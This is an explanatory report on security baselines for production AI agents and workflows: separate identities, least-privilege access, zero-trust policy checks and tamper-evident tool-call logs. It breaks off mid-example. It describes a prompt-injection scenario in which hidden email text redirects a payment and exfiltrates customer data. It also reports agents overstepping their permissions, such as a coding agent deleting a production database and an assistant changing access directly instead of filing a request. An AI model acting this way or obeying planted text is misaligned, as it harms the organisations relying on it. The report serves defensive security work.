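# Security baselines for production AI workflows: separate identities, limited access and tool-call logs

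## What a production AI workflow is and what a security baseline does

An AI workflow is a repeatable automated process in which an AI model takes at least one step. It is in production when an organisation runs it on real data and systems instead of test copies. Companies use such workflows to answer customers, check invoices and write software, with the model reading company data and acting through other programs. A security baseline is the minimum set of controls that every system of a given kind must have before it runs. The usual proposal for AI workflows is to give each one its own identity, limit its access to the data and systems its task needs, and log every action it takes through outside software, together with signals of how well it is working. *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, by the gateway software vendor Zuplo, finds much the same list in official guidance, plus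 a switch that stops a misbehaving agent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

An agent is an AI model that chooses its own next action and carries it out through tools. Often this is a simple loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which it defines more narrowly as systems where programmers fix the order of steps in code and the model only fills in its part. In this report, "AI workflow" includes agents, because both kinds of system read company data and act on company systems, so a baseline has to cover both. The Australian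 Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies and published in May 2026, lists the parts of an agent besides the model as tools, outside data sources, memory and planning, and warns that each one gives an attacker another way in.

In this invented example, a manufacturer pays about 1,200 supplier invoices a month. Its invoice workflow reads supplier emails, looks up the matching purchase order in a finance database and drafts a payment, which a clerk then releases. Invoices arrive in odd formats, so the engineers let the model decide which tool to call next, which makes the workflow an agent. The company also runs a customer-support workflow. To save time, the engineers gave both workflows one service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. That account can read all 40 tables of the finance database and 85,000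 customer records, create payment drafts, grant refunds and send email in the company's name. The invoice workflow needs only two tables, the suppliers' mailbox and the right to create payment drafts.

### One tool call from request to result

A tool call is one request from the model to outside software, with its inputs and result. Suppose a supplier called Alder Paper emails an invoice for £4,200 that cites purchase order 7731.

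The host application, the program that runs the model, first assembles the text the model will read. This text includes the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), the email, and a list of tools with a description of each. The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a common specification for connecting models to tools. Under this protocol, the host's client component requests the list from the tool server, the program that offers the tools.

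The model then produces a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool, here a purchase-order lookup, and an argument, 7731. Nothing has happened in the finance database yet. AI Engineer's developer guide *model context protocol* explains that the model proposes an operation, and ordinary application code performs the accepted call and returns the result. Most of the controls in a baseline apply after the model proposes a call and before the code performs it.

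The host needs a credential to send the call on, which is something a caller presents to prove its identity or permissions, such as a key, a certificate or a token. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate authorization server issues a short-lived token that is valid for only one tool server, and the client attaches it to the call. The model does not need to see the token. The tool server checks the token and, in many systems, then needs a second credential, because the data sits in a database with its own access controls. At the manufacturer, that second credential is the password of the shared service account. Only the account's name identifies the caller to the database, so the database's records look the same whether the query began with an invoice or a customer's complaint.

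The tool server returns the details of order 7731, the host adds them to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step, probably drafting a payment. The newsletter of the software company TinyFish notes that the call itself contains only a name, some arguments and a result. The authority for the call is recorded elsewhere, if at all. An audit log is a record that lets others establish later who did what, when and with what authority, so it needs more than a copy of these messages, which would leave out the authority.

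### What differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software carries out only the actions its programmers wrote into it, whereas a model selects its actions while it runs. These can include actions nobody listed beforehand, and the text the model processes can change which ones it selects.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. Within seconds of a tester mentioning that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents* cites a more damaging case from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS after encountering a credential mismatch. These anecdotes don't show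 how often such things happen, but neither involved an attacker.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published a definition in October 2026 covering incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions caused by text an attacker has planted, because it counts them as instructed. An investigator needs that distinction to find the cause of an incident. It matters less for setting permissions, since an account without the right to delete a database cannot delete it in either case.

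### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

A principal is any person or program that a system can identify and give permissions to. Authentication identifies the principal making a request, and authorization determines whether it may take the requested action. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a vendor's article, uses the example of a tool that deletes a customer. A valid token may let a program call tools in general, but the system must still check separately whether the program may delete this customer, in this dataset, at this time.

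The manufacturer's shared account passes authentication every time, but this is nearly useless for identifying the caller because both workflows use the same account. The alternative is a workload identity, which a system issues to a running program after checking what the program is and where it runs. With separate identities, the database could refuse a refund request from the invoice workflow and allow one from the customer support workflow.

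That refusal is an instance of least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule also applies to borrowed authority. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes a purchasing specialist who can open several document stores. An agent that summarises the documents in one of them may need to read only a single dataset, and does not need the specialist's other rights. A workflow's reach is all the data and systems that its credentials let it read or change, and security writers call the harm possible within that reach the "blast radius". The invoice workflow needs two finance tables but can reach 40, along with every customer record.

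The workflow has only three tools, for reading mail, looking up orders and drafting payments. The account's excess permissions go unused as long as those tools are narrow and sound. If one of them accepts free-form database queries, or an attacker takes over the tool server, all of the account's permissions can be misused.

A harder problem is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable", a question that Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put to the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST. The problem is mild for invoices, because paying a supplier requires the same few records whatever steps the model takes. When an assistant has to help any employee with any task, its designers can't list the records it will need, so they must either guess and grant broad permissions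 in advance or grant permissions as each task comes up.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose an email that appears to come from Alder Paper contains a line in white text on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and telling the reader to pay the account below and send the customer list to a given address. The clerk who opens the email sees a normal invoice, but the model receives the hidden line in the same stream of text as its real instructions and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

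Telling the model in its system prompt not to follow instructions in emails may well help. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, do not count this as a security control, because prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", as Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports. They want a policy check outside the model on every tool call that refuses by default. They also warn against giving one agent sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because the three together create a route for data to leave. The invoice workflow needs suppliers' emails and finance records, but it can send mail outside the company only because it shares an account with customer support. Separate accounts would remove that permission.

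The sender of the poisoned email has no account at the manufacturer but can act through the workflow, which does. This makes the workflow a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its high permissions for someone who lacks them. Hidden text is only one way to do this. A sales clerk with no payment rights could ask the workflow to pay a friend's invoice early. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs record these as actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

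Delegation addresses part of this problem. One principal acts with authority lent by another, and both are still named, so when the sales clerk makes the request, the system can check the clerk's rights as well as the workflow's. Delegation doesn't help with the email, because the supplier never lent the workflow any authority. The defence there has to be a limit on what the workflow may do for anyone. According to Biometric Update, NIST's design principles of October 2026 call for combining delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules to protect against confused deputies.

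### Zero trust

Network designers faced a similar problem before it arose with AI models. Older company networks concentrated their defences at the edge, so an attacker who got past the firewall could move between systems with little resistance. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" for a different approach, in which every request is checked against policy, wherever it comes from. The usual reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request while assuming that an attacker is already on the network.

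A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which checks the request against the organisation's rules and logs its decision, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* uses an airport to explain where these components should go. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the area behind each checkpoint, the "implicit trust zone", should be as small as possible, with checks close to whatever they protect. The manufacturer's shared account is like an airport with a single checkpoint for all its gates.

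For the invoice workflow, the enforcement point could be the tool server or a gateway in front of it. A draft standard from the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes how the enforcement point builds its request to the decision point from the tool call's arguments and the access token sent with the call. When the model proposes a £4,200 draft to Alder Paper, the request would contain the workflow's identity, the action, the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The manufacturer's rule might allow the draft if order 7731 is open, the amount does not exceed the order, and the bank account matches the one on file. The account number from the hidden text does not match, so the rule would reject the draft regardless of how the model read the email.

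The 2020 text fits agents imperfectly. It provides for access by session and allows the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently", but an agent can make many calls in one session. Under the joint guidance of May 2026, each request should get its own decision. An identity check also doesn't detect a misled workflow, because the workflow presents the same valid token as before, so the rule has to examine the contents of the call. Even then, if Alder Paper bills the full £4,200 for paper it never delivered, the draft passes every test, and the company depends on the clerk who releases the payment to notice.

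### What a baseline is, and why each workflow needs its own

A security baseline turns separate identities, limited access and tool-call logs into conditions that somebody can check before a workflow goes live. For an invoice workflow, the checks could be that it has its own account, that the account can open two tables and no others, and that each call leaves a record.

A risk framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, comes before a security baseline. It sets out how an organisation should find, rank and treat its risks, and two companies can follow it faithfully and choose different controls. Technical standards specify how software does something, so that products from different makers work together. OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, specifies how to issue and present a token, but whoever runs the system decides what the token's holder can do. The manufacturer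 could therefore adopt OAuth and still issue a token that gives access to all 40 tables.

A certification is an outside auditor's finding that an organisation meets a published standard. One standard auditors now use is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management. Zuplo notes that it concerns governance and is not itself a technical control, although an audit against it still requires evidence of which agent did what. A law binds an organisation whether or not it agrees. The US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes NIST responsible for writing minimum requirements for federal systems, so a baseline can have legal force for a government agency, while a private manufacturer can choose whether to follow the zero trust publication. These categories can overlap. For example, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has issued a technical standard on baseline security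 requirements for AI.

The manufacturer already has a firewall, a sign-on system and a security policy, and both its workflows pass all three. These company-wide controls cannot show that an invoice reader is able to grant refunds, because what a workflow can do depends on its own credentials. Its access also changes when somebody adds a tool or widens a permission, and a one-time approval for the whole company would not cover the change. Giving each workflow its own account also limits the damage, because the company can cut off the invoice workflow and keep answering customers.

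Baselines take work to maintain, since a company with 200 workflows would need 200 sets of permissions and someone to keep each one up to date. But many workflows can share one decision point and one log store, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security arrangements instead of building a separate discipline. Each workflow then needs its own identity, a short list of permissions and a named owner. How much more to require is a matter of judgement. NIST expects organisations to apply its principles according to the risk of an agent's transactions and the data it can use, so a workflow that summarises public news needs less than one that drafts payments.

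## What official guidance and standards ask for

The official document closest to a security baseline for AI workflows is the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026. Its co-authors are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NIST has worked on a narrower part of the problem, the identity of agents, and has so far published principles and plans but no list of required controls. Both efforts focus on agents, so a workflow whose steps programmers fixed in advance is at the edge of their scope, even if its model reads the same finance records as an agent would.

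### The joint guidance of May 2026

The agencies sort agent risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from agents with more access than they need, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. Design and configuration risks come from how engineers connect the parts. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only once, when it starts. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on uses those old approvals to call account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

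Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside components. Agents can pass an unclear task back and forth until they strain the system's resources, and agents later in the chain may accept made-up results as true. Accountability risks arise when the cause of a problem is hard to find afterwards. If several agents contribute to a wrong payment and each leaves a partial log, an investigator may be unable to tell which one caused it.

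These hypothetical scenarios help match controls to problems, though the agencies give no figures for how often any of them occurs. For example, a separate identity would do little about the agent that switches off updates, because that agent acts under its own identity on a task its owner approved. Removing its permission to change update settings would stop it.

On identity, the agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend that operators keep a register of approved agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not on it. If an engineer at the manufacturer left a test copy of the invoice workflow running, perhaps with a working key, the comparison would reveal it, whereas separate accounts alone would not.

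Official guidance recommends giving each agent only the resources, operations and time it needs, and replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. For high-impact actions, the system should issue a credential only at the moment it is needed. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

The agencies recommend logging each agent's tool use and the results in a form people can read. They also want operators to monitor what happens inside the agent as well as its inputs and outputs. Agents should run where they cannot write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete log records before it is carried out. The agencies acknowledge that this is expensive. Long chains of reasoning produce very large, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find, and their answer is a one-line recommendation to use "storage-efficient logging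 methods".

The agencies treat performance partly as a security matter, because a drop in performance or an odd pattern may mean that someone has compromised the agent or one of its components. They say unexpected behaviour should automatically trigger tighter permissions, but they do not define it, so each operator has to set its own thresholds.

A weakness of the document as a baseline is that it makes roughly a hundred recommendations without ranking them, so an organisation that can implement only some gets little help in choosing. The closest it comes to a minimum is an appendix of prerequisites for introducing any agent. The appendix includes least privilege and expiring credentials, but logging tool calls appears only in the main text.

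### NIST's ten tenets for agent identity

NIST's project began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Besides least privilege, they asked the public what information an agent's identity should contain, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to make agents keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent. They limited the project to agents inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

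Comments closed on 2 April. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that about 650 responses had come in by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his centre starts this kind of work. More respondents favoured extending existing identity standards than starting afresh.

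*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten tenets. Booth presented it on 27 October with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to Biometric Update's summary, the tenets say each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and fixed rules should determine access. A person should be involved when the stakes rise. The agent's actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

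Each record in the manufacturer's finance database could then name the invoice workflow and the accounts department that launched it. NIST's position is that "guardrails alone are insufficient" (guardrails are the instructions and filters that steer a model's behaviour). In practice, this means keeping permissions separate from the model's choices.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and the project aims to close that gap. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says organisations can already issue narrowly limited tokens that work for only one service. The unfinished work includes tying an agent to a consumer's identity, and passing permissions down a chain of people and agents so that the permissions shrink at each step. A company like the manufacturer, which runs a single agent on its own systems, needs neither, so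 immature standards don't justify keeping a shared password.

The project will end with a practice guide that includes example systems NIST builds in its laboratory from commercial products. FedScoop reports that in September the centre running the project outlined a demonstration of agent identity in DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development and release.

### NIST's control overlays, ETSI and OWASP

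NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems, and auditors of US federal systems work from it. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting and adjusting controls. An overlay for agents would be closer to a baseline than the tenets are, because it would consist of specific controls that an auditor can check.

NIST proposed SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems in August 2025. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. Only the predictive AI overlay has an annotated outline, which NIST released for discussion in January 2026. The page was last updated on 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project following the executive order on the term "super intelligence". In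 early December 2026 it still had no draft of either agent overlay.

ETSI's baseline standard for AI, EN 304 223, is already complete. It applies to all AI models and systems, including workflows that are not agents. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of a model and its data, and they require operators to log system and user actions, among other things. None of the principles is specific to agents, so a company that follows the standard still has to decide how to define delegated permissions.

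OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list ranks threats and does not set minimum controls. Hijacking of an agent's goal ranks first, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privilege. A security team can use the list to check an existing baseline for gaps.

### The demands side by side

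The table compares the joint guidance of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners with the August post from NIST and the October tenets as summarised by Biometric Update.

| Control | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NIST post, August 2026 | NIST tenets, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Own keys or certificates for each agent; no access for unregistered agents | Own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system operating the agent | Own identity, traceable to whoever launched the agent |
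| Short-lived credentials | Expire when the job ends | As short-lived as the agent itself | Temporary access, open to withdrawal |
| Check on each request | Yes, at a central policy decision point | No such rule, but names standards that support it | Decisions by fixed rules, apart from the agent; frequency not in the summary |
| Tool-call logs | Tool use and results, in readable form | Not covered | Record of the agent's actions |
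| Logs the agent cannot alter | No write access to logs; a person reviews deletion requests | Not covered | Tamper-evident record |
| Performance monitoring | Yes, also as a sign of compromise | Not covered | Not in the summary |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Warns against relying on it too heavily | When the stakes rise |

Official support for separate identities and short-lived credentials is strong. Support for performance monitoring comes only from the joint guidance. NIST's project concerns identity and authorization, not how well an agent does its job.

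Each request still needs a check even when credentials are short-lived. If the invoice workflow's token expires at 10:00 and the poisoned email arrives at 9:20, the token is still valid. Early expiry mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen token.

### Whether agents may touch sensitive data

In the joint guidance, the agencies state that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the manufacturer's invoice workflow, which reads suppliers' bank details, and any support workflow that opens customer records. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. The manufacturer could, for example, ask its largest suppliers to send invoices in a fixed electronic format, which ordinary software can match to purchase orders.

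NIST's project takes a different position from the joint guidance. Booth and colleagues proposed studying, among other possible uses, an agent that analyses an organisation's security information and acts on it, although they noted that the sensitivity of the data raises the risk. CISA and the NSA co-wrote the joint guidance, so the US government has endorsed both positions.

The conflict is smaller on a closer reading of the Australian Signals Directorate's text. The sentence just before the advice on low-risk tasks tells organisations never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data", a warning that would be unnecessary if agents were never to see such data. Later recommendations, such as separating high-risk agents into their own domains, also make sense only if some agents do risky work. The agencies probably intend organisations to start with low-risk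 tasks and extend an agent's access as they gain experience. They recommend phased deployment, and they link their caution to the fact that security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature.

The agencies' best argument for waiting is that an agent's security is hard to test. Existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reproduce real conditions. According to the agencies, these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. An organisation that cannot establish in advance how an agent will treat sensitive data has a good reason to keep the data away from it.

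Limits on the workflow's account, however, work even if no one has tested the model. They can't protect data the task requires, such as suppliers' bank details, if the workflow can also send email outside the company.

A workflow is better judged by the worst outcome it could cause, and whether anyone could undo it, than by the sensitivity of its data alone. This is close to the agencies' own advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The invoice workflow, with its own restricted account, does fairly well on this test because a clerk can discard a bad draft and the workflow has no route for sending data out. A support workflow that can read 85,000 customer records and email anyone does badly, even if no single record is very sensitive.

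### Whether human approval protects

The agencies say an agent should get human approval before taking any high-impact action. Their examples of actions that need a checkpoint are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want a person to approve high-stakes actions as well.

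In an August post, NIST warned that relying heavily on approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". The post compares agents' requests to an attack on login systems in which a thief who has someone's password triggers one approval prompt after another until the victim taps "yes" to make them stop. When agents ask often, people learn to click "allow" so that the work can continue. Approvals given this way do harm, because the record shows that a person authorised an action nobody considered.

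NIST supports this by analogy with login prompts and offers no measurement of how people respond to agents, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism is plausible, though, and requests add up quickly. The manufacturer handles 1,200 invoices a month with about three tool calls for each, so approving every call would mean 3,600 decisions a month, or 180 on each of 20 working days. Approving only the release of each payment would leave 60 a day. If the company paid routine invoices automatically and asked the clerk only about new bank details or unusually large amounts, a few a day might remain.

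Fewer requests would help, but the clerk also needs the right information. If the screen shows only "Alder Paper, £4,200", even a clerk with plenty of time will release a payment to a fraudster's account. The screen has to show that the bank account differs from the one on file. That fact should come from the finance database rather than the model's summary, because the model may have followed the hidden instruction. A fixed rule can compare the accounts without the clerk, who is more useful for checking that the paper arrived.

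Approval by other agents has a similar weakness. It avoids approval fatigue, but if the second agent reads the same poisoned email, the hidden text may mislead both agents. The second agent is most useful when it sees only the proposed action and the company's own records.

Requests for a person's input can also be a security risk. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to ask for a password and then act as the user. The protocol's specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a badly built tool could still do so.

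NIST mentions one possible remedy for frequent approval requests, a "flight plan" in which a person approves a set of actions before the agent starts. This suits tasks with predictable steps. In the invoice workflow, the steps depend on what each email contains, so the plan would have to be loose enough to cover unusual invoices, or the agent would have to ask the clerk about each one. With the second option, the clerk would still get requests, though fewer of them.

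The agencies and NIST therefore disagree mostly about how much to rely on approval. Both accept it for high-stakes actions, and the October tenets keep it for those actions. Neither the agencies nor NIST supports using it in place of limited access, and an organisation that gives an agent wide permissions and counts on an employee to catch mistakes is taking the risk that NIST describes.

### Who has to comply

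None of the documents in the table binds a private company. The joint guidance makes recommendations, and its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. The tenets appeared in a blog post. Even the October 2026 practices for responding to incidents with agents are voluntary, as National Law Review notes. ETSI EN 304 223 is also optional, although a customer could require it in a contract.

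NIST writes the minimum requirements for US federal agencies, so an overlay for agents would fit into audits they already undergo. The tenets have no similar way into those audits, which makes the missing drafts more important than their title suggests.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act also requires that people can oversee the system and that they remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which is close to the problem NIST describes.

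High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing individuals' credit, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. These duties would normally apply to a workflow that ranks job applications but not to the manufacturer's invoice workflow, even though it handles money.

The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Even once the duties apply, the required logs may fall short of those in a security baseline. Article 12 calls for logging events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It does not mention tool calls or require that the system be unable to alter its own log.

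## A separate identity for each workflow

A workflow has a separate identity when it has a name that no other program or person uses and credentials that only it can present. It has to use that identity with the systems that hold the data. Suppose the manufacturer gave its invoice workflow a separate name on an AI platform, but the workflow still logged in to the finance database with a shared account's password. The database, where a separate identity matters most, could not distinguish the workflow from the account's other users.

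### What the name belongs to

People use "agent identity" for several different things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey based on about 80 papers, standards and industry reports, distinguishes the identities of a model, an agent, a workload and a delegation. A model's identity consists of its weights (numbers learned in training), its architecture and its training data. An agent's identity is a particular set-up of a model, with its instructions, tools and credentials. A workload's identity belongs to a single running process. A delegated identity is authority that a person or organisation has lent, which a model, agent or workload can carry.

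A security baseline should apply to each workflow rather than to the model. Both of the manufacturer's workflows could run on the same model, as could workflows at thousands of other companies. Permissions attached to the model would cover both invoices and refunds. The company might also replace the model with a newer one without changing the invoice workflow's purpose or who is responsible for it.

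A single run is too small a unit for approving permissions. The invoice workflow runs about 1,200 times a month, and nobody will review that many sets of permissions. The workflow's definition (its task, instructions, tools and owner) stays the same from run to run. Permissions follow from the task, so the identity should belong to the definition. Each run then receives a temporary credential under that identity and its own run number, which lets an investigator trace a bad payment to a single email.

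*AI-Auth* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, similarly requires a unique identifier for every agent. Under the draft, the identifier should stay the same for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and audit records both refer to it.

The weakness of this choice is that a workflow's definition can change while its name stays the same. An engineer can rewrite the instructions in a minute. The company therefore needs to record which version of the instructions each run used and repeat its approval when someone adds a tool.

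It can also be unclear where one workflow ends and another begins. If the manufacturer reads invoices for a British and a German branch, it has to decide whether that is one workflow or two. A workable test is whether anyone would want to stop one without the other, or give one a permission that the other lacks. If the German branch keeps its bank details in separate tables, the two need different permissions, and the company should register two workflows.

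### Arrangements that fall short

Many companies already have some kind of identity for their AI workflows. The table compares the common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Name in the database's records | What stops when the company revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account, for both workflows | Both workflows |
| An employee's login | The employee | The workflow and the employee's own work |
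| One application identity for a whole AI platform | The platform | Every workflow on the platform |
| One identity per workflow | The workflow | That workflow |

Running a workflow on an employee's login causes the most confusion, because the records look complete but show the employee's name beside every action, including those the employee knew nothing about. NIST reports that giving agents personal or company logins has quickly become common. This arrangement also causes problems when people change jobs. If the invoice workflow runs on a clerk's login and the clerk leaves, either the payments stop or the company keeps a former employee's account open.

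A platform-wide application identity is still a shared account, used by more workflows, although it does separate AI traffic from human traffic.

### The argument for separating them

The argument for separate identities is that a company must be able to tell from its records which workflow acted, and to cut off one workflow while the others keep running. A shared credential prevents both. If both requirements hold, each workflow needs its own identity.

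Suppose the manufacturer discovers that its service account emailed the customer list to an unknown address. The records need to show which workflow sent it, because the engineers' response depends on the answer. If it was the support workflow, they should examine how it handles customers' messages. If it was the invoice workflow, they should look for a poisoned invoice, and other suppliers' emails may contain the same trick.

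The case for separate identities is weak only where little is at stake. Repairing every workflow is feasible when a company has two, but impractical when it has 200. A clerk releases every payment and answers for it, but that approval does not cover a leaked list. NIST adds that some sectors, such as finance and health, depend on non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards that a particular party carried out a transaction.

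A technical objection is that records can still distinguish workflows that share an account. Databases usually record the time and the caller's network address along with the account name, and often a label that the calling program supplies. If each workflow runs on its own server, the address alone is enough to tell them apart.

If two workflows share a database password, the network address and the label sent by the caller can tell them apart only while the setup stays as the engineers left it. Both workflows may reach the database through the same tool server, which gives them the same address. The caller chooses the label, so a thief with the password can write "support". Matching queries by time doesn't help much. If the support workflow sends a query every six seconds, every invoice query falls within three seconds of one. Biometric Update, summarising the thinking behind NIST's tenets,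 reports that shared or borrowed credentials make it "impossible to tell what acted". That is fair for a system under attack, which is when someone will read the records, but it overstates the problem for a tidy system on a normal day.

Only a separate identity for each workflow lets the company withdraw a credential at once without disturbing anything else. With a shared password, the manufacturer could change the password and give the new one only to the support workflow, but this would interrupt customer support until engineers had found and updated every copy. It would also leave the company with what it should have had from the start, a credential for one workflow. The manufacturer could instead leave the password alone and shut down the invoice workflow's process. That would stop a misbehaving workflow, but not a thief who has copied the password and is using it from another machine.

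Each separate identity is also one more that someone could steal or the company could forget. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million accounts and credentials belonging to software, which found 144 of them for every human identity. If people had to create, renew and delete every identity by hand, separate identities could leave a company worse off than one well-guarded account, so the control depends on automating most of that work.

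### Issuing an identity and taking it back

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs and giving them credentials. SPIRE is software that implements it. In the survey's comparison of standards and guidance, only SPIFFE and WIMSE, a related effort to standardise workload identity, are rated production-ready.

An engineer at the manufacturer first registers the workflow by creating an entry with the name `manufacturer.example/finance/invoice-workflow` and the conditions a process must meet to receive that name. The process might have to run on the finance server, under its own operating-system account, from a program file with a particular hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). The head of accounts payable becomes the owner, with a deputy in case she leaves. Their names go into the company's own register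 because SPIRE covers only programs.

The next step is attestation, which checks what a program is and where it runs. SPIRE has a central server and a helper on each machine, officially called the SPIRE agent (unrelated to AI agents). The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a signed document from the cloud provider. When the invoice workflow starts, it requests its identity from the helper over a connection that exists only inside that machine. The helper checks with the operating system which account the workflow is running under and which file it is running from, and supplies a credential only if both match the entry. The workflow presents no password, so no engineer has to store an initial one in a configuration file, where an intruder would look for it.

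The credential is either a certificate or a signed token. The certificate contains the workflow's name, an expiry time and a public key. The matching private key stays on the machine. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes. The helper fetches a new certificate about halfway through the life of the old one, so nobody has to renew it by hand.

To cut the workflow off, an engineer should first block its name at the database or the policy decision point, which takes effect at the next request. The engineer then deletes the entry so that the helper can no longer renew the certificate. Deleting the entry alone isn't enough, because the existing certificate works until it expires. When the company retires the workflow for good, it also deletes the database account and its permissions. It never gives the old name to a new workflow, because the two workflows' records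 would be hard to tell apart.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that attestation authenticates the container and not its content, so it doesn't guarantee what a trusted process will do next. This matters a great deal for AI because a poisoned invoice, for example, can change a model's behavior without changing the program file. If the model's instructions are stored in a database instead of the program file, someone can also rewrite them without changing the file's hash.

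A small company can start without SPIRE. The large cloud providers issue similar identities to programs that run on their systems. Even a plain database account with its own password, kept in a password vault, gives the invoice workflow separate records and lets the company revoke only that workflow's access. But the password doesn't prove who is using it. NIST raises the same problem with static API keys (fixed codes that a program sends with each request), because anyone who has the key can use it.

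### Acting for a user

The invoice workflow mostly acts for the company. When an email arrives, no employee has asked for anything, so the workflow's own identity is enough. Sometimes, though, it acts on a person's authority, for example if Priya Shah, an accounts clerk, asks it to redo the draft payment for order 7731.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes delegation, which identifies both the user and the agent, from impersonation, in which the agent acts as the user and other systems cannot tell them apart. OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard, supports both.

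Under delegation, the host application sends two credentials to the authorization server. One shows that Priya has signed in, and the other is the workflow's own credential. The server checks both, checks that this workflow may act for this user, and issues a new token for one tool server. Decoded, the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "priya.shah",
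  "act": { "sub": "finance/invoice-workflow" },
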